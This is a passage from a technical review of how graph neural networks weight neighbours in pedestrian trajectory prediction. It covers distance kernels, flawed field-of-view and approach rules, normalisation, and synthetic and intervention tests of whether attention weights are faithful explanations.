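The raw weight for a given distance is also the same in every scene. Under inverse distance, two people 2 metres apart get 0.5 whether they are in a quiet square or a packed station, so this part of the model does not change when a robot is moved from one to the other. Some other distance formulas depend on the scene. *Graph Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series Regression* (2022), which models earthquake stations, rescales all distances to run from 0 to 1 and subtracts them from 1. Its weights are constant because the stations do not move. In a crowd whose separations range from 1 to 4 metres, the same formula would give a pair 2 metres apart a weight of 0.67. If a newcomer increased the maximum separation to 11 metres, that pair's weight would rise to 0.90 although neither person had moved.

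When a rule is readable, people can dispute specific choices in it, such as where it cuts off and how it measures distance. One of the neighbourhoods that Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado define ends at 5 metres. With inverse distance, a person's raw weight is about 0.2 just inside that limit and zero beyond it, so it can jump from one frame to the next as two people walk towards each other. With exponential decay, the raw weight at 5 metres is already below 0.01, so the limit hardly matters. *Density Adaptive Model Based on Motif Matrix for Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction* (2024) rejects a single limit and uses a broader range in sparse scenes than in dense ones. Some of the traffic models listed in *Causal Adjacency Learning for Spatiotemporal Prediction Over Graphs* measure distance along the road network, and a designer of pedestrian models might likewise want two people on either side of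 a wall to count as far apart.

### The printed view rule compares walking directions

Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado define four neighbourhoods:

- people in the agent's field of view
- people in view and within 5 metres
- people who are approaching
- people who are in view and approaching.

The 180-degree field of view and the 5-metre limit come from psychological studies. Anyone outside the neighbourhood gets no link, and so no weight, however near they are.

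The printed test for the field of view keeps neighbour $j$ if the two people's velocities have a positive dot product:

$$v_i \cdot v_j > 0$$

To compute a dot product, multiply the two eastward speeds, multiply the two northward speeds, and add the results. It is positive when the two walking directions differ by less than 90 degrees. Neither person's position appears in it, although whether someone is in view depends on where they are. A test for a 180-degree view would combine the agent's own heading with the direction to the neighbour:

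$$v_i \cdot (p_j - p_i) > 0$$

For a narrower view, the right-hand side becomes $\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert p_j-p_i\rVert\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is half the viewing angle.

The agent starts at (0, 0) and walks east at 1 metre per second. We consider six other people one at a time, giving positions in metres and velocities in metres per second.

| Other person | Position | Velocity | $v_i \cdot v_j$ | Printed rule | $v_i \cdot (p_j - p_i)$ | Actually in view | Distance |
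|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following behind | (−2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | keeps | −2 | no | constant |
| Walking towards the agent | (3, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 | drops | 3 | yes | shrinking |
| Crossing from the right | (2, −2) | (0, 1) | 0 | drops | 2 | yes | shrinking |
| Standing ahead | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | drops | 2 | yes | shrinking |
| Slower walker ahead | (4, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | keeps | 4 | yes | shrinking |
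| Faster walker ahead | (3, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | keeps | 3 | yes | growing |

The printed rule gets only the last two right. It keeps the follower, whom the agent cannot see, and drops the person walking straight at the agent. It also drops the person crossing, who will reach (2, 0) at the same moment as the agent if neither changes course. The rule drops everyone who is standing still, including someone directly in the agent's path, because their velocity is zero.

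The corrected rule needs a walking direction, which an agent standing still doesn't have, so the designer would have to use the agent's last walking direction or the direction its body faces. Links also become one-way, since a follower sees the person ahead but that person doesn't see the follower. The printed rule cannot produce one-way links, because the dot product is the same whichever person comes first.

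The printed rule can still be useful for prediction because it selects people who are walking roughly the same way. Mohamed and colleagues cite an estimate that 70% of pedestrians tend to walk in groups, and a companion's path is a good guide to one's own. Nguyen and Liu's kernel has a term explicitly named for walking in the same direction. If a network with the printed rule predicts well, the result supports using shared direction but is not evidence that a field of view helps.

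### The printed approach rule selects people who are moving away

For the approach rule, the text and the formula disagree. The text describes neighbours whose distance to the agent is shrinking, while the printed condition selects those whose distance is growing. This may just be a misprint, with the inequality the wrong way round, and the program that produced the results may well do what the text describes. The distance between two people shrinks when

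$$(p_j - p_i)\cdot(v_j - v_i) < 0$$

The two errors combine in the fourth neighbourhood, which requires a person to be both in view and approaching. With both rules as printed, only one of the six people qualifies, the faster walker ahead, who is moving away from the agent. If only the approach rule is a misprint, correcting it leaves just the slower walker ahead. With both rules corrected, four people qualify: the one walking towards the agent, the one crossing, the one standing still and the slower walker ahead.

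Even the corrected approach rule is crude. It gives the same value, −6, for the person at (3, 0) who is about to walk into the agent and for someone at (3, 10) who walks west at 1 metre per second and will never come closer than 10 metres. A designer who cares about collisions would compute how close the two will come if neither turns. *Higher order Relational Reasoning for Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2024) argues that pairwise methods, including Social-STGCNN, fall short because people tend to flock. This objection applies to all the kernels above, since none of them changes a pair's raw weight because of what a third person is doing.

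Two short formulas and some arithmetic were enough to find these problems, which is good evidence that kernels are readable. A GAT could also learn to ignore everyone who walks towards the agent, but nobody would discover this by reading $a$ and $W$. The kernels' names can still mislead. An engineer who trusted the label "field of view" would have a plausible but false account of which people affect the model's output.

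### What normalisation does to a readable weight

Social-STGCNN adds the self-link, rescales the raw weights by node degree (the $\lambda$ in the earlier formula), and multiplies each message by the rescaled weight rather than the raw one.

After normalisation, the same distance no longer always gives the same weight. If two people are alone and 2 metres apart, each person's own message gets a weight of 0.67 and the other's gets 0.33. In the line of four people, the message from the neighbour at 2 metres gets 0.17, although the raw weight is 0.5 in both cases. A reader can still calculate the final weight, but needs to know everyone's position.

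The self-link also makes the weights depend on the unit of distance. Under inverse distance, a neighbour exactly 1 metre away has the same raw weight as the pedestrian, and a closer neighbour has more. If two people are alone and half a metre apart, each gives a weight of two thirds to the other's message and one third to their own. If the same positions were in centimetres, each would give 98% of the weight to their own message.

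In one respect this arrangement is better than softmax attention without a self-link, which always gives a lone neighbour a coefficient of 1. In Social-STGCNN, a lone neighbour 20 metres away gets 0.05, so the layer can give all neighbours almost no weight. *Attentional-GCNN* uses the same normalisation, but it applies a softmax before adding the self-link, so the neighbours' weights already sum to 1. Every row then sums to 2, and after normalisation the coefficient on a person's own message is exactly 0.5 if they have at least one neighbour. A lone neighbour 20 metres away gets the other 0.5, about ten times as much as in Social-STGCNN.

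A graph Laplacian changes the signs as well. This matrix is standard in graph theory, and NetworkX's *normalized_laplacian_matrix*, a function in a Python library for graphs, computes the normalised form. With $A$ for the weighted adjacency matrix, $D$ for the diagonal matrix of node degrees and $I$ for the identity matrix, it equals

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$$

The minus sign makes the neighbours' weights negative. For the line of four people, with inverse distance and no self-links, the pedestrian's own weight is 1 and the neighbours' weights are −0.49, −0.27 and −0.18. *Graph Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series Regression* transforms its distance weights this way and explains the identity matrix as a way to include each node's own features.

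Those negative numbers mean that the layer subtracts the neighbours' messages from the pedestrian's own, not that the neighbours repel the pedestrian. The layer's output therefore describes how the pedestrian differs from the people nearby. If all four people have the same message, say 1, the Laplacian gives the pedestrian 0.06, while the normalisation in Social-STGCNN gives 0.97. Training can flip every sign at once through $W$, but in a single layer it cannot give the pedestrian and the neighbours the same sign.

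"Laplacian" can refer to different matrices in pedestrian and traffic papers, so a reader has to check the equation for a minus sign before the adjacency term. *Semantics-STGCNN* (2021) uses the word for $\Lambda^{-1/2}(A+I)\Lambda^{-1/2}$, the Social-STGCNN normalisation, which keeps positive neighbour weights positive. *Social Force Embedded Mixed Graph Convolutional Network for Multi-class Trajectory Prediction* (2024) does the same.

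### Distance between positions or between velocities

This assumes that Social-STGCNN uses the formula as published. Mohamed and colleagues define each person's attribute as their observed location, so the kernel depends on the distance between two people. According to *Attentional-GCNN*, however, the public implementation builds the matrix from the relative velocity of neighbours. If so, the same formula produces very different weights. The table compares the two sets of weights, with velocities in metres per second.

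| Pair | Inverse distance between positions | Inverse difference between velocities |
|---|---|---|
| Companions 1 m apart, velocities differing by 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Strangers 30 m apart, velocities differing by 0.1 | 0.03 | 10 |
| Two people 2 m apart, walking towards each other at 1.3 each | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Two people standing still, 0.5 m apart | 2 | 0 |

When the kernel uses velocities, the distance between people doesn't affect the weight. Strangers at opposite ends of a square get the same large weight as companions if they walk at similar velocities. The last row comes from the rule that sets the weight to zero when the difference is zero. That rule makes sense for positions, since two people can't occupy the same spot, but for velocities it removes the link between any two people who are standing still.

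Later papers can be misread in the same way. In *Attention-aware Social Graph Transformer Networks for Stochastic Trajectory Prediction* (2023), each node holds a displacement per unit of time, and the adjacency matrix comes from the "L2 distance" between nodes, which could mean the distance between two people or the difference between their displacements.

*Attentional-GCNN* describes giving closer neighbours higher weight, but its printed softmax uses $\exp(d)$ instead of $\exp(-d)$. For neighbours at 1, 2 and 4 metres, the printed version gives weights of 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, so the farthest person gets the most weight. This too may be a misprint. A kernel's formula describes the model only as far as the program matches it, so anyone who relies on one should print the matrix for a few simple scenes and compare it with the formula.

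### A weight that the designer supplied

The kernel weights describe a choice someone made before training and don't show how the trained network uses it, even when the formula is right, the code matches it and the reader has allowed for normalisation.

The all-ones kernel gives every neighbour a weight of 1 in every scene, so its weights can't explain a prediction. A network trained with that kernel may still depend heavily on some neighbours and hardly at all on others, because the messages it has learned to send differ. Inverse-distance weights don't show this dependence either, since they are calculated from distance alone and use nothing the network has learned, although a plot of them looks more informative.

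In Social-STGCNN, a lot of learning happens after the kernel. The version that Mohamed and colleagues prefer has one graph layer, which uses a separate matrix for each of the 8 observed frames, followed by five convolution layers that learn how to combine the frames. Suppose one neighbour starts 1 metre away and ends 4 metres away, while another does the reverse. The first neighbour's raw weight falls from 1 to 0.25, and the second's rises from 0.25 to 1. If training makes the later layers rely on the last frame, the second neighbour's message has four times the raw weight of the first's in that frame. If training makes them rely on the first frame, the ratio is reversed, even though the two trained networks have identical kernel weights.

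The weights don't show the direction of an effect either. A companion and an oncoming stranger who are both 2 metres away get the same raw weight of 0.5. Only the learned parts of the network can make a pedestrian keep straight beside the companion but swerve to avoid the stranger.

A person outside the neighbourhood has a weight of zero, so with a single graph layer they send no message to the agent in that frame, whatever training does. This rules out any influence on the agent's prediction only if the person stays outside the neighbourhood in all 8 frames and the later layers process each agent separately. It is unclear whether the later layers in Social-STGCNN do this. Mohamed and colleagues write that these layers are not permutation invariant, which suggests that they may mix people according to their place in the list. But the paper also says that reordering the people from the input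 onwards leaves the predictions unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with such mixing.

An engineer can tell from the formula that a model with this kernel gives nearer people larger raw weights. But whether the model predicted a swerve because of the nearest person depends on the trained network. To test that, the engineer has to remove or move that person in the input and see whether the predicted path changes, as with attention.

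## Tests on artificial tasks where the right neighbour is known

Researchers can't tell from recordings whether a neighbour changed a pedestrian's path, because they can't film the same moment again without the neighbour. To check whether a learned weight falls on the right neighbour, they therefore generate their own data using a rule that determines in advance which neighbours matter.

According to *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), many studies of complex systems treat an attention weight as a proxy for the strength of an interaction. An artificial task tests this assumption directly, and such tests are overdue in some fields, but they do not test faithfulness.

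### One relevant neighbour out of two

Neumeier and colleagues built about the smallest test possible. A central node has links to two other nodes and to itself, and each node holds a single number, with the smallest at the centre. The network must output the difference between the number of the one relevant neighbour and the central number. The relevance of neighbour $j$ to the central node 0 is

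$$r_j = \sin(x_j - x_0)$$

and the neighbour with the higher relevance is the right one. The central node's relevance to itself is sin 0 = 0, so it is never the answer, although GATv2's softmax includes it. The researchers generated 20,000 samples and trained networks with one layer and one head on the prediction error alone, without ever supplying the right coefficients.

The difficulty depends on the range of the numbers. In the easy task they run from 0 to π/2, where the sine only rises, so the neighbour with the larger number is always right. In the harder task they run from 0 to π, and the right neighbour is the one whose difference from the central number is closest to π/2, or about 1.57. If the neighbours hold 1.5 and 2.5, the right one is 1.5 when the central number is 0 and 2.5 when it is 1, so the network can't solve this task by ranking the neighbours in the same order every time.

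The table shows how often the highest coefficient fell on the right neighbour, and the mean prediction error.

| Network | Easy task, right neighbour | Easy task, error | Harder task, right neighbour | Harder task, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATv2 | 100% | 0.029 | 49.7% | 0.135 |
| Separate matrix for the node's own features | 100% | 0.000 | 49.7% | 0.105 |
| Separate matrix and softplus | 100% | 0.000 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
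| Own features reuse a matrix from the score | 100% | 0.000 | 93.7% | 0.039 |
| Reused matrix and softplus | 100% | 0.000 | 96.4% | 0.020 |

On the easy task, every network ranked the neighbours correctly. The four modified networks gave the right neighbour a coefficient above 0.9 in more than 80% of samples, while GATv2 generally gave it a much lower one. Someone reading GATv2's coefficients would pick the right neighbour but wrongly conclude that the other one mattered too.

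Counting all of this spreading as an error seems a little unfair. The target depends on the central number as well as the neighbour's, and in GATv2 the central number can reach the output only through the self-link. If GATv2 gave the right neighbour a coefficient of 1, which Neumeier and colleagues define as the ideal, it would lose the central number, which it has to subtract. The modified networks carry the central number to the output by another route, so they can give the neighbour a coefficient of 1 without losing it.

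On the harder task, GATv2 did no better than choosing at random between the two real neighbours. Parameters that would have done better existed, but training did not find them. GATv2 had two hidden units, which are enough to compute how far $x_j - x_0$ lies from π/2 by the same construction that lets it compute a distance along a line.

### Why the training signal disappears

In each hidden unit of GATv2's scoring function, the input to the LeakyReLU for neighbour $j$ is $u_j = r x_0 + l x_j$, plus a constant. Training has to find $r$ and $l$. Only $r$ lets the central number affect how the neighbours rank. For a single sample, the gradient for $r$ is proportional to

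$$\sum_{j<k} \alpha_j\,\alpha_k\,(A_j - A_k)\,(s_j - s_k)$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention coefficient, $A_j$ is the sum of the entries in $j$'s message, and $s_j$ is the slope of the LeakyReLU at $u_j$. That slope is 1 for a positive input and a small constant, such as 0.2, for a negative one. If all the inputs have the same sign, the slopes are equal, every term is zero, and the sample does nothing to improve $r$.

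With a central number of 1, neighbours at 1.5 and 2.5, $r = 0.5$, $l = 1$ and no constant, the inputs for the self-link and the two neighbours are 1.5, 2 and 3. Raising $r$ by 0.1 raises all three by 0.1, so the softmax coefficients stay the same. With $r = -2$, the inputs are −1, −0.5 and 0.5. The same increase in $r$ then raises the last output by 0.1 but the other two by only 0.02, which changes the coefficients and the prediction error.

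Small, sparse graphs are the most vulnerable to this problem, because the gradient is summed over all nodes and all pairs of neighbours, and a three-node star has few pairs. The task probably worsens the problem by using no negative numbers, so a unit with positive $r$ and $l$ always gets inputs of the same sign. A frame with 15 pedestrians gives more chances of mixed signs. However, traffic models often use star graphs, with the target vehicle at the centre.

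One repair replaces LeakyReLU with softplus, $\ln(1+e^x)$, whose slope changes continuously. At inputs of 2 and 3 the slopes are 0.88 and 0.95, so their difference is no longer zero. The other repair reuses the matrix that contains $r$ to carry the node's own features straight to the output, which gives $r$ a training signal that does not pass through the softmax.

The network in the second row of the table has a separate matrix for the node's own features, which makes subtraction possible, but it keeps the LeakyReLU. This change reduced the error on the harder task, but selection stayed at 49.7%. Adding softplus to the same network raised selection to 98.2%, which is good evidence that the missing gradient caused the bad choices. Even then, the largest error was 1.677, about the same as GATv2's 1.658.

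The figures in the table come from one random start, but Neumeier and colleagues also trained each network from 100 random starts and plotted the results. GATv2 performed worst overall. The network with a separate matrix and LeakyReLU trained successfully only from favourable starts, while the softplus versions were more consistent. So two engineers could train the same architecture on the same data and get coefficients that identify different neighbours as important.

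They conclude that a high attention score can suggest which node is relevant but does not measure how relevant it is. The results support this for GATv2. The conclusion seems slightly harsh for the best modified network, whose top coefficient was right in 98.2% of cases, although its coefficients were less concentrated on the harder task than on the easy one.

### Attention trained with the known answers

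Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019), in *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, had already found that the starting point of training could decide the result. They studied attention over all the nodes of a graph, where each coefficient is how much a node counts towards one answer about the whole graph. In one task, the network had to count the green nodes in a graph of red, green and blue ones. The correct attention gives every green node the same weight and all other nodes zero.

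In 100 runs from random starts, accuracy came close to 100% only when attention was nearly perfect. The researchers never saw a network recover from badly initialised attention, even with longer training. They call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because attention needs good features to identify the important nodes, but the current attention coefficients scale the features' training signal. Their networks also deleted nodes whose coefficients fell below a threshold. A GAT keeps every neighbour, so mistakes early in training may do less lasting damage to it.

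Training the attention on the known answers raised one network's accuracy from 11% to 89% on test graphs that were larger and contained new colours. The same type of network reached 26% with no attention, so attention trained without the known answers gave lower accuracy than no attention.

Knyazev and colleagues also measured how well different methods found the green nodes, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen relevant node scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Attention coefficients learned without supervision reached 0.72. Removing one node at a time and scoring it by how much the output of a network without attention changed reached 0.99. Removal had a smaller advantage on their other tasks and did worse in one case. They then used the removal scores as training targets for attention, and a stronger network reached 73%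 on the difficult graphs, close to the 75% it reached with the true answers.

### Simulated crowds with known influences

Sun, Kauvar and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction Modeling with Multiplex Attention*, used a task closer to walking through a crowd than colour counting is. They simulated five agents who start on the edge of a circle, each assigned another agent to follow. At every step, each agent heads for its leader's current position, and ORCA, a program widely used to simulate crowds, steers the agents around each other. The models received only the paths, and the researchers checked whether each agent's largest weight fell on its leader.

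The table shows results from tests under conditions that differed from training. Neural relational inference (NRI), from *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems* (2018), infers an explicit interaction graph from the paths. The last two rows are versions of the new model, IMMA.

| Model | Leader found, agents twice as fast | Leader found, twice as many agents |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing among the other agents | 25% | 11% |
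| GAT followed by a recurrent network | 22.0% | 19.8% |
| NRI | 55.1% | 34.6% |
| IMMA with one attention graph | 78.0% | 62.1% |
| Full IMMA | 78.8% | 64.3% |

The GAT's weights were close to useless for finding the leader among five agents. But IMMA also computes its weights with a softmax over the other agents, so the GAT's result is not evidence against attention in general. IMMA computes its attention graph once from the whole observed path and reuses it for every predicted step. It encodes each agent separately before the agents exchange messages, so information about a leader can reach the follower only through the graph. When Sun, Kauvar and colleagues switched an agent's leader by hand in one trained model, the agent's predicted path turned towards the new leader and the other predictions stayed intact.

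Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, measured influence more directly. They ran the same scene in ORCA with and without one agent, and measured the average distance between the target agent's two paths. That distance is the removed agent's true effect. An agent with an effect below 0.02 counts as non-causal. An agent with an effect above 0.1 counts as a direct cause if the target could see it at some point, and as an indirect cause otherwise. A hidden agent can still affect the target, for instance by making a visible agent step aside.

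One study removed the same agents from the inputs of six prediction models and compared the change in each prediction with the true effect of removing them. The average error ranged from 0.024 to 0.049 for non-causal agents, from 0.33 to 0.72 for direct causes, and from 0.35 to 0.72 for indirect causes. A closer look at one model, AutoBots, showed that it usually underestimated effects, particularly indirect ones.

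Rahimi and colleagues conclude that recent models are already partly robust to the removal of non-causal agents, but a model that ignored every neighbour would do better on these agents than all six models, with an error below 0.02. The large errors on causal agents are more informative, although they measure whole models and not the weights inside them.

The labels also depend on removing one agent at a time. In the simulator, the target agent often changed its path when more than two neighbours labelled non-causal were removed together. Each neighbour can look unimportant while the others are present, as can happen when two neighbours send the same message.

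### Known graphs of particles and table columns

Physics simulations can test whether a network recovers the strength of an interaction as well as its existence. Geng, Kevrekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Hamiltonian Graph Inference Networks*, simulated a ring of 32 particles, each coupled to its nearest, second-nearest and third-nearest neighbours with strengths of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. Their network learns a separate number for every pair of particles, and these numbers had the same ratio as the true strengths. When they computed the weights with a GAT, NRI or a Transformer instead, the plotted weights did not match the true ones. The paper gives no scores for this comparison.

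The obstacle here is more likely to be the input features than softmax. Every particle has the same set of interaction strengths, so coefficients that sum to one could reproduce their ratios. But a particle's features are its displacement and momentum, which don't show where it sits on the ring, so a GAT with only those features cannot distinguish a nearest neighbour from a distant particle in the same state. A free parameter for each pair avoids this problem, but it works only if the same particles keep interacting, whereas the pairs in a crowd change whenever somebody walks in or out.

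Learned interaction strengths can reflect the true ones. *GroupNet* (2022) tests this with a fixed charged particle that repels a moving one. The learned strength rises in proportion to the charge, although the model was not given the charge during training.

Results on tabular data are more discouraging. In *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning*, Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) generated ten-column tables from known graphs of which columns depend on each other. They trained one attention model and three graph networks to predict one column from the rest, then compared the learned weights with the true links. The AUROC was about 0.5 for all four, no better than chance, even with 100,000 training samples. BDgraph, an older statistical method, scored close to 1 on the tables with linear relationships. Restricting the networks to the true links improved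 most of their predictions, especially when data were scarce.

This applies only partly to moving agents. Training a network to predict one column gives it little signal about the links among the other nine, because when it receives all nine values as input, only the target's own links matter for the prediction. The AUROC still counts every link. By contrast, a crowd model that predicts everyone's path gets a training signal about each person's neighbours.

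### How a fixed kernel would do on the same tasks

A kernel that matches the rule behind the data identifies the right neighbour every time, with no training. On the star graph, $\sin(x_j - x_0)$ would score 100% on both tasks. On the easy task, the right neighbour is always the farther one, so plain distance would also be perfect, while inverse distance would give the most weight to the wrong neighbour in every sample. On the harder task, with neighbours at 1.5 and 2.5, inverse distance favours the neighbour at 1.5 whether the central number is 0 or 1, which is right in only one of the two cases.

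In the follow-the-leader simulation, distance is little help in identifying an agent's leader at the start, because the leader may be anywhere on the circle. A kernel based on whom the agent is walking towards should do much better. In the simulation by Rahimi and colleagues, agents see only people who are nearby and within a 210-degree field of view, so a distance limit combined with a correct field-of-view rule would closely match who can directly influence an agent. With one graph layer, it would still miss the indirect causes. Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado's printed rule compares walking directions, so it would drop oncoming people, whom ORCA's agents have to avoid.

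A kernel's weights don't show whether its rule is right for the task. Inverse distance gives the same weights whether or not nearness matters. A high prediction error may hint at the problem, but the learned layers can partly compensate and mask it. Attention weights don't reveal the problem either. The GATv2 networks that chose neighbours no better than chance still produced coefficients that summed to one. The kernel's mistake is at least the same after every training run, while attention's can depend on the random start. However, training attention can also find the right neighbour when nobody knows the rule.

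*Interacting Particle Systems on Networks* (2024) uses recorded paths to estimate the kernel as a mixture of preset functions, together with a weight for each pair of agents. It reports that the estimates are robust even when no such mixture equals the true kernel. *Joint Discovery of Graph Structure and Dynamics in Stochastic Interacting Particle Systems* (2026) notes that when the weights and kernel are both estimated, the data alone cannot determine the size of a weight, because doubling every weight and halving the kernel produces exactly the same motion. Making the weights sum to one removes this ambiguity, but that choice of scale is only a convention.

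Whoever writes the simulator also determines which kernel will perform best on it. The star graph has one relevant neighbour, one number per node and no noise, while a pedestrian may respond to several people by different amounts, and to different people a second later. Failure on such a simple task is a reason to doubt a network's weights in a real crowd, but success would not show that the weights are correct in a crowd.

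Even the crowds simulated with ORCA differ a lot from real ones. On ETH-UCY, Rahimi and colleagues report an ADE of 1.28 metres for ORCA's predictions and 0.51 for AutoBots, each with a single predicted path. An agent that influences a simulated pedestrian may therefore not influence a real one. Some of what AutoBots learns from ORCA still seems to apply to real crowds, because training it to rank the simulated influences correctly, alongside its normal training on real paths, reduced its ADE on ETH-UCY from 0.517 to 0.494 metres.

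## Tests that alter attention in trained networks

An artificial task can show whether attention picks the right neighbour, but not whether the trained network relies on that neighbour. To test that, researchers change the network's attention weights, or the inputs used to compute them, and measure how much the output changes. Language researchers did this first, and graph network researchers still cite the debate that followed.

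### The argument over attention in text models

In these text models, words take the place of neighbours. The network turns each word into a list of numbers, uses softmax to give each word a weight, and predicts from the weighted sum. Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

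One study ranked the words of each text by attention weight and again by gradient, which is how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word while the attention weights stay fixed. It compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. When a recurrent network read the text in both directions before the attention layer, tau averaged between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset. Ranking words by the effect of leaving each one out gave similarly low agreement with the attention ranking.

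Jain and Wallace then shuffled the attention weights among the words, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the prediction. In one film review, the network put a large weight on "waste" and judged the review negative. Moving that weight to "was" left the prediction the same, and shuffling the weights typically changed it by only 0.006. By contrast, moving the weights did change the positive predictions in a task of detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words almost determine the answer.

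Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that a weight shows how much an item matters to the layers after attention. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and recomputed the prediction, as the removal formula does for a neighbour. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class.

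Serrano and Smith also removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the predicted class changed. Ranking by gradient often needed fewer removals than ranking by attention. In every model that mixed information between words before attention, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

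Both papers attribute much of the problem to recurrent networks mixing information between words. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that handles each word separately, tau rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. In Serrano and Smith's models without mixing, attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. A recurrent network can spread the information in "waste" over the whole sentence, so the weight at that position no longer applies to that word alone. It may also make the messages similar, in which case their average hardly depends on the weights.

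These results are more favourable to attention in pedestrian models than the title *Attention is not Explanation* suggests. In Social-BiGAT, the recurrent network processes each person's path separately, so the graph attention layer receives features that describe one person each, much like the inputs to attention in the text models where it did well. But after one graph layer, each person's features also contain information about the neighbours, so the coefficients of a second layer have the same problem as attention over a recurrent network's output.

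### The reply, and the state of the debate in 2026

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights, which detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and treated each text separately. A real network has to produce the weights for every text from one set of parameters, so weights that work for one film review may be ones that no trained network would produce. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights.

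*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the alternative weights in Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments performed less reliably than the learned ones. According to *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021), Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a model's output depends on the definition of explanation, the dataset and the model.

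Two previously suggested checks on attention weights apply directly to crowd models. One compares a model's performance with that of the same model using equal weights. If equal weights do just as well, the learned weights are probably not what makes the model work. The other trains the model from several random starts and compares the resulting weights. Both take little compute by the standards of this field, but unfortunately plots of attention coefficients often appear without them.

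In *Concept Graph Convolutions*, Magister and Liò (2026) write that it is still contested whether attention provides valid explanations, and that their own design has to treat attention with care. They also describe an experiment in which attention did not increase people's trust compared with other kinds of explanation. The experiment measured people's reactions and did not test faithfulness.

Recent work on large language models is mostly cautious about using attention weights to explain behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines models told not to use a certain word. The word's mention in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it obeyed, so attention did not separate the two outcomes. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), the inserted text that drew the most attention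 had no effect on behaviour, though this comparison covers only 36 matched cases. Both studies average the weights over heads, which can hide influence.

### Following a link through several layers

Shin and colleagues argue that researchers have judged graph attention by a poor summary, its average over layers. Their correction, GAtt, which they presented at a conference in 2025, instead follows the order in which the network computes its output.

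That order forms a computation tree with the target node at the root. One level down are the nodes that send it messages in the last layer, including the target itself. Below each of those are the nodes that send it messages in the layer before. The same link can appear several times in the tree. In a two-layer network, a link into the target appears once in each layer, while a link between two other nodes can appear only in the first.

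For a two-layer network, a target $v$ and a link that carries messages from $j$ to $i$, GAtt's sum of products is

$$\phi^{v}_{j \to i} = \alpha^{(2)}_{vi}\,\alpha^{(1)}_{ij} + [\,i = v\,]\;\alpha^{(2)}_{vj}$$

The numbers in parentheses mark the layer, and the square bracket is 1 if the link ends at the target and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example, this gives 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475.

In models with only one graph layer, which include many crowd models, the GAtt score equals the attention coefficient, so GAtt adds nothing. The score also leaves out the messages, although a link's effect depends on them too.

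### How well the scores predict the effect of a link

To test faithfulness, Shin and colleagues trained networks with one attention head to classify the nodes of seven graphs, four of scientific papers linked by citations and three of university web pages linked by hyperlinks. For 100 target nodes in each graph, they dampened each link that could affect the target by setting its raw score to zero before the softmax, and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The table gives the correlation between that fall and the link's score in two-layer networks.

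| Graph | GAT, GAtt | GAT, average | GATv2, GAtt | GATv2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Citeseer | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pubmed | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Arxiv | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Cornell | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Texas | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Wisconsin | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Random scores gave correlations within 0.08 of zero. So the original GAT's coefficients contain a lot of information about which links matter, and averaging loses most of it. Multiplying along the path matters more in deeper networks. When Shin and colleagues added up the link's coefficients without multiplying, the correlation on Pubmed fell from 0.88 to 0.77 with two layers, and from 0.85 to 0.42 with three.

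Using more heads weakened the correlation in three-layer GATs but reduced it little or not at all in two-layer networks. When Shin and colleagues used eight heads and averaged their coefficients before applying GAtt, the three-layer correlation dropped from 0.86 to 0.70 on Cora and from 0.85 to 0.60 on Pubmed.

It is hard to tell how much of the 0.85 comes from learned attention. GAtt gives higher scores to links near the target, partly because they appear more often in the tree, and these links would tend to matter more even if every coefficient were equal. Shin and colleagues compared GAtt with averaging and with random scores. A stricter test would put equal coefficients into the same formula, similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's check. A distance kernel could also supply the coefficients, since GAtt needs only a weight for each link in each layer.

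### Why GATv2 does so much worse

The results for GATv2 suggest that a better attention mechanism is not necessarily a better explanation. Shin and colleagues attribute the gap between GATv2 and the original GAT to GAT's fixed ranking, which they say makes its coefficients behave more predictably. Magister and Liò choose the original scoring function for their network because a single ranking for all nodes is easier to interpret. If they are right, the property that makes GAT's coefficients easier to explain also prevents it from ranking the nearest person first for everyone.

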